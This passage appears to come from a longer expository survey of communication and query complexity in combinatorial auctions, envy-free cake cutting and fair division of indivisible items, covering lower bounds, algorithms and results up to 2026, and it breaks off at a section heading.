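With n people and m items, selling everything to the highest bidder guarantees 1/n of the best total value. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more takes at least on the order of e^(m/2n²)/n² bits. Roughgarden (2015) gives a short proof in *Lower Bounds in Algorithmic Game Theory*. Everyone sees the same list of t ways to divide the items into n shares, one per person. Each person privately marks some of the divisions and is happy if she gets her whole share from a division she marked. The list is built so that one person's share in any division overlaps every other person's share in every other division. All n people can therefore be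 happy if they all marked the same division, but at most one can be happy if no two people marked the same one. An auctioneer who guarantees more than 1/n of the best total value can tell these two situations apart.

Long lists of this kind exist because random divisions almost always work. If each item goes to a random person, two given shares from different divisions fail to overlap with probability at most e^(−m/n²), so t can be about e^(m/2n²)/n.

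It remains to show that telling the situations apart takes at least t/n bits. If no two people have marked the same division, each division has n + 1 possibilities: nobody marked it, or exactly one of the n people did. That makes (n + 1)^t cases. Now take all the cases that lead to the same conversation. For each division, at least one person left it unmarked in all of them. Otherwise, we could combine people's marks from different cases to get a case in which everyone has marked that division, and it would lead to the same conversation and so the wrong verdict. Each division therefore has at most n possibilities, so one conversation covers at most n^t cases. There must be at least (1 + 1/n)^t conversations, and distinguishing that many takes at least t/n bits.

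For three people and 300 items, Nisan and Segal's formula gives about 1.3 million bits. For ten people it gives less than one bit, so the bound matters only if there are many more items than people. When the number of people, n, is larger than the square root of the number of items, m, a simple procedure does better than selling everything together. Each person names the bundle with the highest ratio of value to the square root of its size. The person with the highest ratio gets her bundle and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items. This guarantees 1/√m of the best total value. With 10,000 items and 1,000 people, that is 1%, compared with 0.1% for selling everything together.

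All these bounds concern the hardest inputs, which might be rare. Nisan and Segal address this by constructing probability distributions over valuations that are hard on average. Under one of them, in which people's valuations are correlated, securing noticeably more than 1/n of the best total on average takes exponentially many bits on average. For two people with independent valuations, they prove the weaker result that securing 99.5% of the best total on average can take exponentially many bits. Each person draws a random collection of acceptable halves from a distribution chosen so that, after a short conversation, the two will misjudge whether any even split suits both at least 1% of the time. Each such mistake loses at least half of the best total.

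Nisan and Segal don't claim that either distribution is realistic. They show that averaging does not by itself remove the difficulty, but an auctioneer who knows something about real bidders may still face a much easier problem.

### How structure changes the count

The first case is identical items, where people care only about how many they get. The dual of such a valuation also depends only on the number of items, so the same proof applies, and finding a best split takes m numbers. Finding a nearly best split takes far less communication. Suppose 1,000 items are worth $1 in total to each of two people, and each rounds her values down to the nearest cent. As the number of items rises from 0 to 1,000, her rounded value goes up by a cent 100 times, and she can report where each step occurs in 10 bits. The two reports take 2,000 bits, and the best split under the rounded values is worth at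 most two cents less than the true best. For a million items, 4,000 bits are enough. In general, O(log m) bits suffice for any fixed number of people and any fixed error.

It also helps if the items are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes anyone want less of another. A left shoe and a right shoe aren't substitutes, because a buyer who can no longer afford the left one doesn't want the right one either. With substitutes, one price per item is always enough to support a best split, so the oracle needs only m numbers instead of 2^m − 1.

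Nisan and Segal also show how to find these prices. The auctioneer proposes a price for each item and a target for each person's net benefit. Anyone who could beat their target at those prices names a bundle that would do so. Each reply rules out many combinations of prices and targets, and a standard linear optimisation algorithm uses these replies to converge on the right prices. The number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of people, items and digits of precision.

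The exponential bound also holds under a slightly weaker condition called submodularity, which means that an extra item is worth no more to someone who already has more items. All substitutes valuations are submodular, but finding a best split of m items under submodular valuations in general requires communicating at least C(m, m/2) − 1 numbers. In the hard cases, everyone wants about half the items, and different halves differ in value by at most 1/m of the value of the full set. With 30 items, guaranteeing more than 98.3% of the best total takes at least 155,117,519 bits. The auctioneer can easily guarantee half of the best total by offering the items one at a time and giving each to the person who gains most from it.

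Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *The Communication Complexity of Local Search*, prove that finding a local optimum, a split that no small change can improve, still takes exponential communication, even with submodular valuations. Checking whether a split is a local optimum is easy, since each person only has to consider small changes to her own share.

Two broader classes are also widely studied. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. XOS valuations are the narrower of the two classes, and in them a person's value for a bundle is the highest of several additive totals. For example, someone with several possible projects might value a bundle by the total its items would add to the project they suit best. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg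 and Zhang, 2025) lists the best guarantees that polynomial communication allows if people are honest. The table converts these guarantees into shares of the best total.

| Valuations | Largest share that polynomially many bits can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | on the order of 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 50% |
| XOS | 63% |
| Submodular | between 63% and 82% |
| Substitutes | 100% |

The limit for subadditive valuations follows from a small change to the n-person proof. Roughgarden adds 1 to each person's value for every non-empty bundle. Every non-empty bundle is then worth 1 or 2, so two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The best total is either 2n or at most n + 1, and telling these apart is as hard as before. Subadditivity therefore limits how much value people can lose by keeping the conversation short, but finding a best split remains just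 as hard.

An auction can be very simple when valuations are structured and the seller knows something about the bidders. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, consider XOS buyers whose valuations come from independent distributions. The seller posts one price per item, and the buyers arrive in turn and buy whatever they like best from the remaining items. On average, this achieves nearly half of the best total value, and the seller can set the prices after seeing only O(log log m) sample valuations from each distribution.

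It can also help to know who could receive which item. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2026) studies items that can each go to only one of two people, like strips of land between neighbours. Each person is drawn as a point, and each item as a line between the two people who could receive it. If the drawing is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops, people can find a best split even with unrestricted valuations. Starting from the outermost branches, each person tells the next one the best total for her branch with and without the item they share, so she sends only two numbers, however complicated her valuation is. If the drawing may contain loops, the problem can be as hard as the general one, even if no two people share more than one item.

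Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang show that adding bidders with very simple wishes can make the problem harder. A single-minded bidder wants one particular bundle and can name it in m bits, so if all the bidders were single-minded, they could just report their wishes in full. But adding many of them to an auction with many subadditive bidders lowers the best possible guarantee from 50% to 33%, and adding them to an auction with many XOS bidders lowers it from 63% to 50%.

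One hard case is a grid of items with a row for each XOS bidder and a column for each single-minded bidder. Each single-minded bidder wants her whole column. Each XOS bidder wants items only from her own row, and has an exponentially long private list of small sets of columns that would satisfy her. The best split gives the XOS bidders a small set of columns that is on all their lists, and gives the single-minded bidders the rest. If there were no single-minded bidders, each XOS bidder could have her whole row, because no two XOS bidders want the same item. When both kinds are present, the auctioneer has to find a set of columns that suits all the XOS bidders at once, which takes exponentially many bits. The difficulty of a joint decision therefore depends on how people's wishes fit together, as well as on how complicated each person's wishes are.

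### What further rounds add

The procedures for substitutes and for trees depend on people hearing earlier messages. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013), in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, study what happens when everyone must send one message at the same time. In their simplest case there are n people and n items, and each person wants any one item from a private list. If each person can send only a short message, she has to choose a few items to name without knowing what others want. Many people may name the same item, even though some would have been just as happy with an item nobody named. If each sends n^ε bits for some small ε, no deterministic method can guarantee much more than 1/n^(1−ε) of the largest possible number of matches.

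When more rounds are allowed, a number proportional to log n is enough to bring the expected number of matches close to the maximum, with each message taking only O(log n) bits. Prices start at zero. In each round, everyone without an item names one at random from those she likes best at current prices. Each named item goes to someone who named it, and its price rises slightly, which steers people away from the most contested items.

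Interaction helps with bundles too. For substitutes, finding a best split takes exponential communication in one round but only polynomial communication over many. For subadditive valuations over m items, polynomially many bits can guarantee half of the best total over many rounds, but not much more than 1/m^(1/4) of it in one round. Ignoring constants, that is a tenth for 10,000 items. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) shows that guaranteeing any constant share with polynomial communication requires at least about log m / log log m rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows with the number of items, but very slowly.

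### What honesty costs

The bounds so far assume that people tell the truth. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, ask how much more communication is necessary if people will lie whenever lying benefits them. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a painting at a whole number of dollars from 0 to 127. Ann can state her value in seven bits, and Ben can say in one more bit whether his is higher. That is enough to decide who should get the painting, but Ann has a reason to exaggerate. To remove that reason, the auctioneer would have to charge her roughly Ben's value, which his one-bit answer doesn't reveal. Fadel and Segal prove that no system of payments can make honesty worthwhile in this kind of protocol without additional bits.

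If the goal is the highest total value, the extra communication is modest. After the people have found a best split, each reports what her share is worth to her, and the auctioneer pays her the sum of the others' reports. Everyone's payoff then equals the total value, so nobody gains by steering the group away from the best split. But the payments add up to n − 1 times the total value. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids this expense by charging each person for the loss that her presence causes the others. The obvious way to calculate the charges is to repeat the procedure once without each person, which multiplies the communication by about n + 1. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, find that verifying the charges takes no extra communication when each person wants only one item. With several units of each good, it can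 multiply the communication by as much as about n.

For other goals, honesty can require far more communication. In another example from Fadel and Segal, a manager has a private goal, and an expert has both the knowledge to achieve it and preferences of her own. The conversation would be short if the manager announced the goal and the expert said how to reach it, but the expert would then slant her advice. She will answer honestly only if she doesn't know the goal, so she has to report almost everything she knows, which takes exponentially more bits.

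Approximate methods also make it harder to reward honesty, because VCG payments generally do so only if the method finds a best split, which takes exponential communication for most classes of valuations. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proved the first gap between what methods can guarantee when buyers are assumed honest and when the method must reward honesty. With two honest XOS buyers, polynomial communication is enough to guarantee 75% of the best total, but any method that also rewards honesty needs exponential communication to guarantee more than about 74.6%. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap for three bidders who are each subadditive or single-minded. With polynomial communication, the guarantee is 50% if they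 are honest, but less than 36.6% for deterministic methods that reward honesty.

In these results, honesty has to be best for each person only when the others behave as the rules expect for some valuation. A stricter standard, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be best however the others behave. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) shows that this standard makes finding a best split exponentially hard even for substitutes. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) extends the result to rough approximations. With polynomial communication and no randomness, the guaranteed share for substitutes must shrink at least as fast as (log m / m)^(1/7), ignoring constants. This bound applies to methods that never pay bidders and never leave an honest bidder worse off for taking part.

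This happens because the auction is interactive. Suppose Ben decides, for no sensible reason, to help Ann if her first message is X and hurt her if it is Y. Ann might then send X even when the truthful message is Y. To prevent this, the auctioneer has to guarantee Ann a good result whatever Ben does, or make Ben commit himself before he hears her message. Both remedies limit how far later messages can respond to earlier ones, so the auction loses much of the benefit of having several rounds. Randomness helps a great deal. For any XOS valuations, Rubinstein and Singla's randomised method meets the strict standard and secures a share on the order of 1/log log m on average.

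### From bundles to human values

The exponential bounds arise when the value of one part of an outcome may depend in any way on which other parts are present. The parts can be items for sale, but they can also be, for example, 30 optional clauses in a policy. If a person's value for the policy is the sum of her values for its clauses, she can describe it with 30 numbers. If pairs of clauses can also interact, she needs up to 465 numbers. If every combination of clauses can matter in its own way, she needs more than a billion.

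Suppose that two people each find some of the 2^30 possible policies acceptable, with no pattern to which ones. Finding out whether any policy suits both is the film problem with 1,073,741,824 films, so it takes 1,073,741,825 bits. The number is exponential because the policy has to suit both people; one person who knew her favourite policy could name it in 30 bits.

Nobody has formed a billion separate opinions about policies, so people's values presumably have much shorter descriptions. Nisan and Segal compare their result to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can meet a few reasonable conditions for all possible preferences. That theorem led researchers to study which preferences particular rules handle well, and Nisan and Segal want auction designers to say which valuations their auctions can handle. Anyone who claims to learn what people want from a few answers should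 likewise say which preferences their method can handle, because the claim depends on an assumption about which parts of an outcome interact.

Even if the assumption is right, we need questions that can reveal the short description, and finding the odd bundle of shoes with value queries was very slow.

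## How many questions does it take to divide a cake fairly?

Cake cutting avoids the difficulty behind the exponential bounds for auctions, because each person's values for separate parts of the good add up. In this field, a cake is any good that people can divide at any point and whose parts they value differently, such as a plot of land or time on a shared machine. Ann may want the end with the chocolate and Ben the end with the fruit, but the mediator dividing the cake knows none of this at first.

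Mathematically, the cake is the interval from 0 to 1. The whole cake is worth 1 to each person, and no single point is worth anything. A share may be one slice or several slices from different places. Since tastes can vary at infinitely many points, no finite number of questions can fully reveal a valuation. The mediator instead tries to learn enough to divide the cake fairly, and how many questions that takes depends heavily on what "fair" means.

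### Two kinds of question

Researchers usually count questions in the Robertson–Webb model, which takes its name from the mathematicians Jack Robertson and William Webb. The mediator may ask two kinds of query:

- An Eval query: "How much is the slice from x to y worth to you?"
- A Cut query: "If a slice starts at x, where must it end to be worth v to you?"

Two queries are enough to divide a cake fairly between two people. Harvard's lecture notes *Cake Cutting* (2026) show this using divide-and-choose. The mediator asks Ann where to cut so that the left part is worth exactly half to her. Suppose she says 0.3. The mediator then asks Ben what the slice from 0 to 0.3 is worth to him. If it is worth at least half, he gets it and Ann gets the rest. Otherwise, Ann gets it and Ben gets the rest. Either way, Ann's share is worth exactly half to her, and Ben's is worth at least half to him.

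These two answers may contain a lot of information, because they are exact numbers with possibly endless digits. *Communication Complexity of Cake Cutting* (2017) considers queries with a limited number of possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. If the number of cuts is also limited, even a division that gives everyone within ε of a fair share takes Ω(log(1/ε)) of these queries. For example, finding Ann's halfway point to within a millionth of the cake's length by repeated halving takes 20 yes-or-no questions. Bounds in the Robertson–Webb model count exact answers, so they do not translate directly into bits.

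### Giving everyone at least 1/n

A division is proportional if each of the n people gets a share worth at least 1/n of the cake to her. Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a simple method in the 1940s. Everyone marks where a slice from the left end would be worth 1/n, the person with the leftmost mark takes that slice, and the others repeat this with what remains. For eight people, this takes 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 Cut queries.

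In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster method, which halves the group at each step. With eight people it works as follows:

1. Everyone marks the point that has 4/8 of the cake's value to its left. The mediator cuts at the fourth mark from the left. The four people with the leftmost marks will share the left part, and the other four will share the right part. Everyone thinks her group's part is worth at least 4/8.
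2. In the left group, everyone marks the point with 2/8 of the whole cake's value to its left. In the right group, everyone marks the point for 6/8. The mediator cuts at the second mark in each group, which produces four pairs. Everyone thinks her pair's part is worth at least 2/8.
3. In each pair, both people mark the eighth that lies in the middle of their part, such as 3/8 for the second pair. The mediator cuts at the first mark, and the person who made it takes the left slice.

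With eight people, each person answers three Cut queries, 24 in total, and gets a slice worth at least 1/8 of the cake to her. With n people, each answers about log₂ n queries. For 1,024 people, halving takes 10,240 queries, while the older method takes 524,799.

A constant number of questions per person is not enough. Gerhard Woeginger and Jiří Sgall proved that Ω(n log n) queries are necessary if everyone must get a single slice, and Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs extended the bound to shares made of several slices. Just counting outcomes, as we did for rankings, would not prove these bounds, because one exact answer can distinguish infinitely many cases. Edmonds and Pruhs's idea is easiest to follow for single slices.

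The widths of the shares add up to 1, so at least half of the people must get a slice no wider than 2/n that is still worth 1/n to them. An adversary can make such slices hard to find. For each person, she divides the cake into thirds of equal width, one rich third with half the value and two poor thirds with a quarter each. She divides each third in the same way, and so on until the pieces are 1/n wide. At each level, the value per unit of width rises by half in the rich third and falls by a quarter in the poor ones. A narrow slice can be worth 1/n only if it touches a piece that lies in the rich third at roughly 41% of the levels or more.

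The adversary chooses which thirds are rich as the queries arrive. Whenever a query involves a point, she places that point in a poor third at every level where she still has a choice. She can do this for Cut queries too, because for any value the mediator names, some order of the three thirds puts the answer in a poor one. Any other piece of the cake lies in the same thirds as the queried point down to some level, where the two fall in different thirds. Only at that level can the query reveal a rich third containing the piece. Each query involves two points, so it reveals at most two such thirds. As there are log₃ n levels, each person with a narrow slice must answer a number of queries proportional to log n. The total is therefore Ω(n log n), which matches the halving method. Randomness does not improve on this if everyone must get a single slice, according to *An Ω(n log n) Randomized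 Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* (2026).

This bound applies to the total number of Cut and Eval queries. Even and Paz also conjectured that no deterministic method could divide the cake fairly with O(n) Cut queries, however many Eval queries it used, and Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they would bet against a substantial improvement on n log₂ n. Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, set out to prove the conjecture. They found an argument that works for methods like halving, which ask everyone about one position before moving to the next. The argument failed for methods that question one person at length, so they designed a method of that kind, which uses O(n) Cut queries and O(n²) Eval queries. Their method disproves the conjecture, which had stood for 42 years because nobody had found a better method, but it doesn't affect the proved bound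 on the total.

### Why ruling out envy costs more

In a proportional division, someone may still prefer another person's share. *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Gasarch, 2026) gives an example in which Alice values her own share at 7/18, Bob's at 1/18 and Carol's at 10/18. Alice has more than a third of the cake by her own measure, but she would rather have Carol's share. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If the whole cake is handed out, an envy-free division is always proportional, because each person's values for the n shares add up to 1 and no share is worth more to her than her own, so hers must be worth at least 1/n.

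Divide-and-choose is envy-free for two people. John Selfridge and John Conway found a method for three in the early 1960s, and it takes fewer than 15 queries, according to *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Amanatidis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2018). We can follow the method on an example from *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026). The left, middle and right thirds of a cake are worth 1, 1 and 1 to Ann, 1, 2 and 4 to Ben, and 1, 2 and 5 to Cleo. Each person's value is spread evenly within each third. Their totals can differ because nobody compares values between people.

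Ann cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally, which are the left, middle and right thirds. Ben and Cleo both want the right third. Ben cuts off half of it so that the rest is worth the same to him as the middle third. Cleo then chooses first and takes the trimmed piece, which is worth 2.5 to her. Ben takes the middle third and Ann takes the left. Nobody envies anybody so far, but the trimmings still have to be divided.

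Ann thinks her piece is worth 1, Cleo's is worth 0.5 and the trimmings are worth 0.5, so she would not envy Cleo even if Cleo got all the trimmings. Researchers say that Ann dominates Cleo. Ben now cuts the trimmings into three parts he values equally, and Cleo chooses one, then Ann, then Ben. This divides the whole cake, and nobody envies anybody, because Cleo chose first, Ann chose before Ben and cannot envy Cleo anyway, and Ben values the three parts equally.

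Handing out the last of the cake is much harder with more people. Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009 that any method for envy-free division among n people must ask Ω(n²) questions. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) proves a version of this bound for randomised methods, and its argument is very short when the method is deterministic.

Suppose everyone answers as if each slice is worth exactly its length. An envy-free division must then give everyone the same total length, 1/n. Each query involves at most two points of the cake. If Ann has answered fewer than (n − 1)/2 queries, there are at most n − 2 such points, so they leave a gap longer than 1/n somewhere. Ann's own share is too short to fill the gap, so someone else, say Ben, gets part of it. From her answers, the mediator knows only the gap's total value. Her answers would be the same if she valued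 a small piece of Ben's share in the gap a little more and the rest of the gap very slightly less. Ben's share would then be worth more to her than her own, and the mediator could not know.

Each of the n people must therefore answer at least (n − 1)/2 queries, which makes at least n(n − 1)/2 in total. Eight people need at least 28 queries, while 24 are enough for a proportional division. For 1,024 people, the corresponding numbers are 523,776 and 10,240. The bound is quadratic because each person's answers have to establish that every other share is no better than her own. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi show that randomized methods that succeed only with some fixed probability still need Ω(n²) queries in expectation.

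### From a tower of exponents to n³

In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a method that always ends with an envy-free division, but for four or more people it can take arbitrarily many queries, depending on people's tastes. In 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published the first method with a limit on queries that depends only on n, the number of people. The limit is a tower of six n's, each raised to the power of the ones above it. For five people, three levels of the tower already make a number with 2,185 digits. In 2023 Georgy Sokolov reduced the limit to n^(8n²(1+o(1))), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Ignoring that term, the limit for ten people is a 1 followed by 800 zeros.

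These methods extend what Ann, Ben and Cleo did. The mediator hands out part of the cake without creating envy, and continues until everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it. The outsiders can then leave with what they have, and the group divides the rest. The mediator sometimes creates new dominations by going back to an earlier round and swapping slices. For example, if Ann needs to dominate Ben, he can swap his slice for one that he likes almost as much but that she considers much worse than her own. But another pair may need the same slice for a different swap. Aziz and Mackenzie avoided such conflicts by going through an enormous number of rounds, so that every swap could use a different round.

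In September, Ye and Bai's *Cutting Down the Tower* (2026) showed that polynomially many rounds are enough. If only a few rounds offer a swap that would help a particular pair of people, the mediator doesn't swap in those rounds and deals with that pair in another way. The remaining pairs have so many rounds to choose from that each can have its own. This reduces the limit to n^O(1) · 2^n. The factor 2^n comes from trimming slices, which still takes exponentially many queries. In October, Psomas's *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (2026) gave a method with a slightly worse limit, 2^O(n log n), but a short, elementary proof.

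Also in October, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, used randomness to remove the exponential. Envy is easy to remove with money, because a mediator can assign the shares sensibly and pay anyone who still envies someone. Here the mediator can compensate people only with cake, and a slice worth exactly 0.01 to Ann may be worth 0.02 to Ben, who then envies her. The method compensates each person with cake worth exactly the right amount to them and nearly the same amount to everyone else. Sampling random points of the cake achieves this accuracy without too many queries. The mediator checks the result of each step against people's exact answers and tries again if it fails, so chance affects only the number of queries, not the fairness of the division. On average, Õ(n³⁰) queries are enough, where Õ is like O but also ignores logarithmic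 factors.

In November, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi reduced the average number of questions to O(n¹² log n) with more economical payments. Their bound also applies to chores, where people want as little as possible. Aziz reports that Mackenzie and Suzuki have since reached Õ(n⁵) for cake.

Aziz found a deterministic method with O(n⁶ log n) queries that November. Trimming was the bottleneck because the right trims depend on who ends up with which piece, and there are n! possible assignments. His method considers all of them at once, which requires no extra queries because only queries count in this model. The mediator uses a shared table of answers to make estimates for every assignment, then tests the median estimates. Each failed test eliminates at least half of the remaining assignments. For ten people, 22 rounds of questions are enough because 22 halvings narrow the 10! assignments to one,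 which is also why ranking ten options takes 22 comparisons. However, the calculation can take on the order of n! steps.

On December 2, Ye (2026), in *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, proved that the optimal deterministic method takes Θ(n³) queries. His method permanently settles each of about n² comparisons between a person and a share, using O(n) queries per comparison on average. His lower bound was the first improvement on n² since 2009. The proof uses tiny differences in value to encode a digit for each of many small groups of people, and any correct method must ask on the order of n² queries per group to find that group's digit. The bound holds even if everyone's tastes are arbitrarily close to uniform.

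| Date | Result | Queries for exact envy-freeness | Type of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Procaccia | at least Ω(n²) | deterministic |
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | at most a tower of six n's | deterministic |
| 2023 | Sokolov | at most n^(8n²(1+o(1))) | deterministic |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | at most n^O(1) · 2^n | deterministic |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | at most Õ(n³⁰) on average | randomised |
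| November 2026 | Farhadi and Hajiaghayi | at least Ω(n²), at most O(n¹² log n) on average | randomised |
| November 2026 | Aziz | at most O(n⁶ log n) | deterministic |
| December 2026 | Ye | Θ(n³) | deterministic |

Within ten years, the upper bound fell from a tower of exponents to n³, while the lower bound rose only from n² to n³. Judged by the best method of 2016, envy-free division among a few dozen people would have looked hopeless. But the huge upper bound reflected the methods known at the time, and only a lower bound can show that every method needs many questions. Likewise, if current methods need too many questions to learn what people want, that alone doesn't show that better methods would too. For randomised methods, the true number is still unknown, but it lies between n² and n³. The upper limit holds because Ye's method, which makes no random choices, can also be used where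 randomness is allowed.

A method with a polynomial upper bound on queries can still be impractical. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's proof, the bound for a single repair attempt includes a constant factor above 10¹⁴⁴, which the Õ notation hides.

### Small changes to the goal

All these envy-free methods may give people several slices from different places. Someone who needs uninterrupted time on a shared machine wants a single slice. An envy-free division into single slices always exists, but Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that for three or more people, no method can always find one with finitely many queries. With three people, the mediator makes only two cuts and can't correct a small error in either one by adding a small piece from elsewhere.

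If people tolerate a little envy, the problem becomes finite again. Say that a division is ε-envy-free if nobody thinks another share is worth more than ε above her own. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, collect the bounds and add several of their own. They fix the number of people and let ε shrink:

| People | Enough | Necessary |
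|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 queries, with no envy at all | |
| 3 or 4 | O(log(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 5 | O(log²(1/ε)) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 6 | O(1/ε) | Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| 7 or more | O(1/ε) | Ω(1/ε^(1/3)) |

Making the tolerance a thousand times smaller multiplies the lower bound on queries for seven people by ten, but for three or four people it adds only a fixed number of queries. Nobody yet knows which of these patterns holds for six people.

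For five people, Mackenzie and Suzuki search a family of divisions in which two of the five slices already have satisfied owners. The family has only two adjustable parameters, so the mediator can keep halving the region that contains a solution. For seven people, they hide a long path in the valuations so that every nearly envy-free division reveals where the path ends. An exact answer to a Cut or Eval query can have infinitely many digits, but it reveals only a few steps of the path. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude developed the proofs under the researchers' direction, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the deterministic query bounds.

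The number of queries needed changes even more if some parts of the cake are bad. A plot of land may include a polluted corner, and a part that one person wants may be a burden to another. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that in this case, with three or more people, no function of n alone can bound the average number of queries. This holds even if people accept several slices and some envy, and the method may fail most of the time.

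Their adversary always keeps a stretch at the right end of the cake that every acceptable division has to cut. Everything to the left of it is either bad for everyone, or good for one person and bad enough for the others. If one person got the whole stretch, the others would envy her too much. Suppose the mediator asks Ann about a point inside the stretch. The adversary doesn't change Ann's tastes, so her answer is consistent with her earlier ones. For everyone else, the adversary makes the part of the stretch to the left of that point bad and the rest of the stretch better, so that the whole cake is still worth 1 to each of them. Any acceptable division still has to cut the shorter stretch that remains, and the adversary can repeat this indefinitely. Each repetition makes the good parts better and the bad parts worse, so the proof does not apply if there is a fixed limit on how much good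 and bad the cake can contain.

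## How does the standard of fairness change the number of questions for indivisible items?

A mediator dividing a cake can correct a small error by handing over a sliver, but a piano or a painting can't be split. If two people both want the only painting, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other, so no method can guarantee an envy-free division of indivisible items. Researchers therefore use weaker standards, and two of the best known require very different numbers of questions even though they differ by a single word.

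A division is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if, whenever one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. It is envy-free up to any item (EFX) if removing any single item would end it, even the least valuable. Nobody actually removes anything. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*, illustrate the difference with three items, which could be these:

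| | Ring | Clock | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $5 | $3 | $1 |
| Ben | $5 | $1 | $3 |

Suppose Ann gets the ring and the clock, and Ben gets the lamp. Ben's share is worth $3 to him and Ann's is worth $6. Without the ring, Ann's share would be worth only $1 to him, so the division is EF1. Without the clock, it would still be worth $5, so the division is not EFX. Giving Ben both the clock and the lamp passes both tests. The fair-division website Spliddit maximised the product of people's values, so it would have chosen the first division, with a product of 24, over the second, with a product of 20.

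### Finding an EF1 division

*Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (Oh, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2018) adapts divide-and-choose for two people. The mediator lines up the items and uses repeated halving to find the item where the side Ann values more changes from the right to the left. The mediator adds that item to whichever side is worth less to Ann without it, and Ben takes the side he prefers, so he doesn't envy Ann. If Ann envies Ben, his side must include that item, and removing it would end her envy.

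With 1,400 items, 11 comparisons find the tipping item, one more places it, and Ben's choice brings the total to 13 questions. The method relies only on free disposal, which ensures that adding an item to the left side never lowers that side's value, so valuations don't have to be additive. In Spliddit's largest case, ten siblings dividing about 1,400 items filled in a spreadsheet with a value for every one.

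Any deterministic method must ask more questions as the number of items, m, grows. Suppose Ann and Ben want only the same two items, so an EF1 division has to separate those two. Each comparison splits the items into three groups: those only in the first bundle, those only in the second, and the rest. An adversary can always answer as if both valuable items were in the group with the most remaining candidates, so at least a third of the candidates remain. With 1,400 items, at least six candidates are left after five comparisons. Any division then puts at least three of them on the same side, and both valuable items could be among those three, so the method needs at least six comparisons. Oh and colleagues proved the general Ω(log m) bound for value queries, and *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Comparison-Based Queries* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended it to comparisons of bundles.

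Richard Lipton and colleagues published a simple method in 2004. The mediator hands out items one at a time, always to someone nobody envies. If everyone is envied by somebody, there must be a circle of people in which each envies the next, and each of them takes the next person's bundle. Any remaining envy would end if the last item added to the envied bundle were removed. The method works for any number of people with unrestricted valuations, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of items, m.

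In November, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, proved that O(n⁸ log m) comparisons are enough for additive valuations. For each fixed n this matches the lower bound, which was previously an open question even for four people. They explain their method mainly for chores, for which EF1 means that removing one chore from a person's own bundle would end her envy. With four people it works as follows:

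1. The mediator sets aside the heavy chores, so that each remaining chore is a tiny part of the remaining burden for everyone. The number set aside has a limit that depends on n but not on m.
2. He divides the rest into three bundles, each of which everyone considers more than a quarter of the burden. This is possible because a random split of many small chores gives bundles close to a third each.
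3. A fourth bundle starts empty, so everyone likes it best. The mediator moves chores into it from the ends of the other three until nobody likes it best any more.
4. Near this switch, he finds a combination of cuts where one person can take the fourth bundle and the others can each take a different one of the remaining three. A theorem from topology guarantees that there is one.
5. He returns the heavy chores one at a time, swapping bundles around circles of envy as before.

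Finding the right cuts is the hard part, since a million chores can allow about 37 quadrillion combinations. The mediator can search them quickly because moving the leading cut forward never requires another cut to move back. In each round, he tests a middle position for the leading cut, using blocks of chores to limit the number of comparisons. Each round discards more than a quarter of the remaining combinations, so he needs at most 133 rounds for each choice of leading cut.

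The factor n⁸ is 65,536 for four people. Handing out chores one at a time takes O(n²) comparisons per chore, so if we ignore constants, the new method needs fewer questions only when there are more than about 65,000 chores. A typical inheritance has far fewer items, but a mediator who approximates a cake by cutting it into tiny pieces could have that many.

### Checking can take longer than finding

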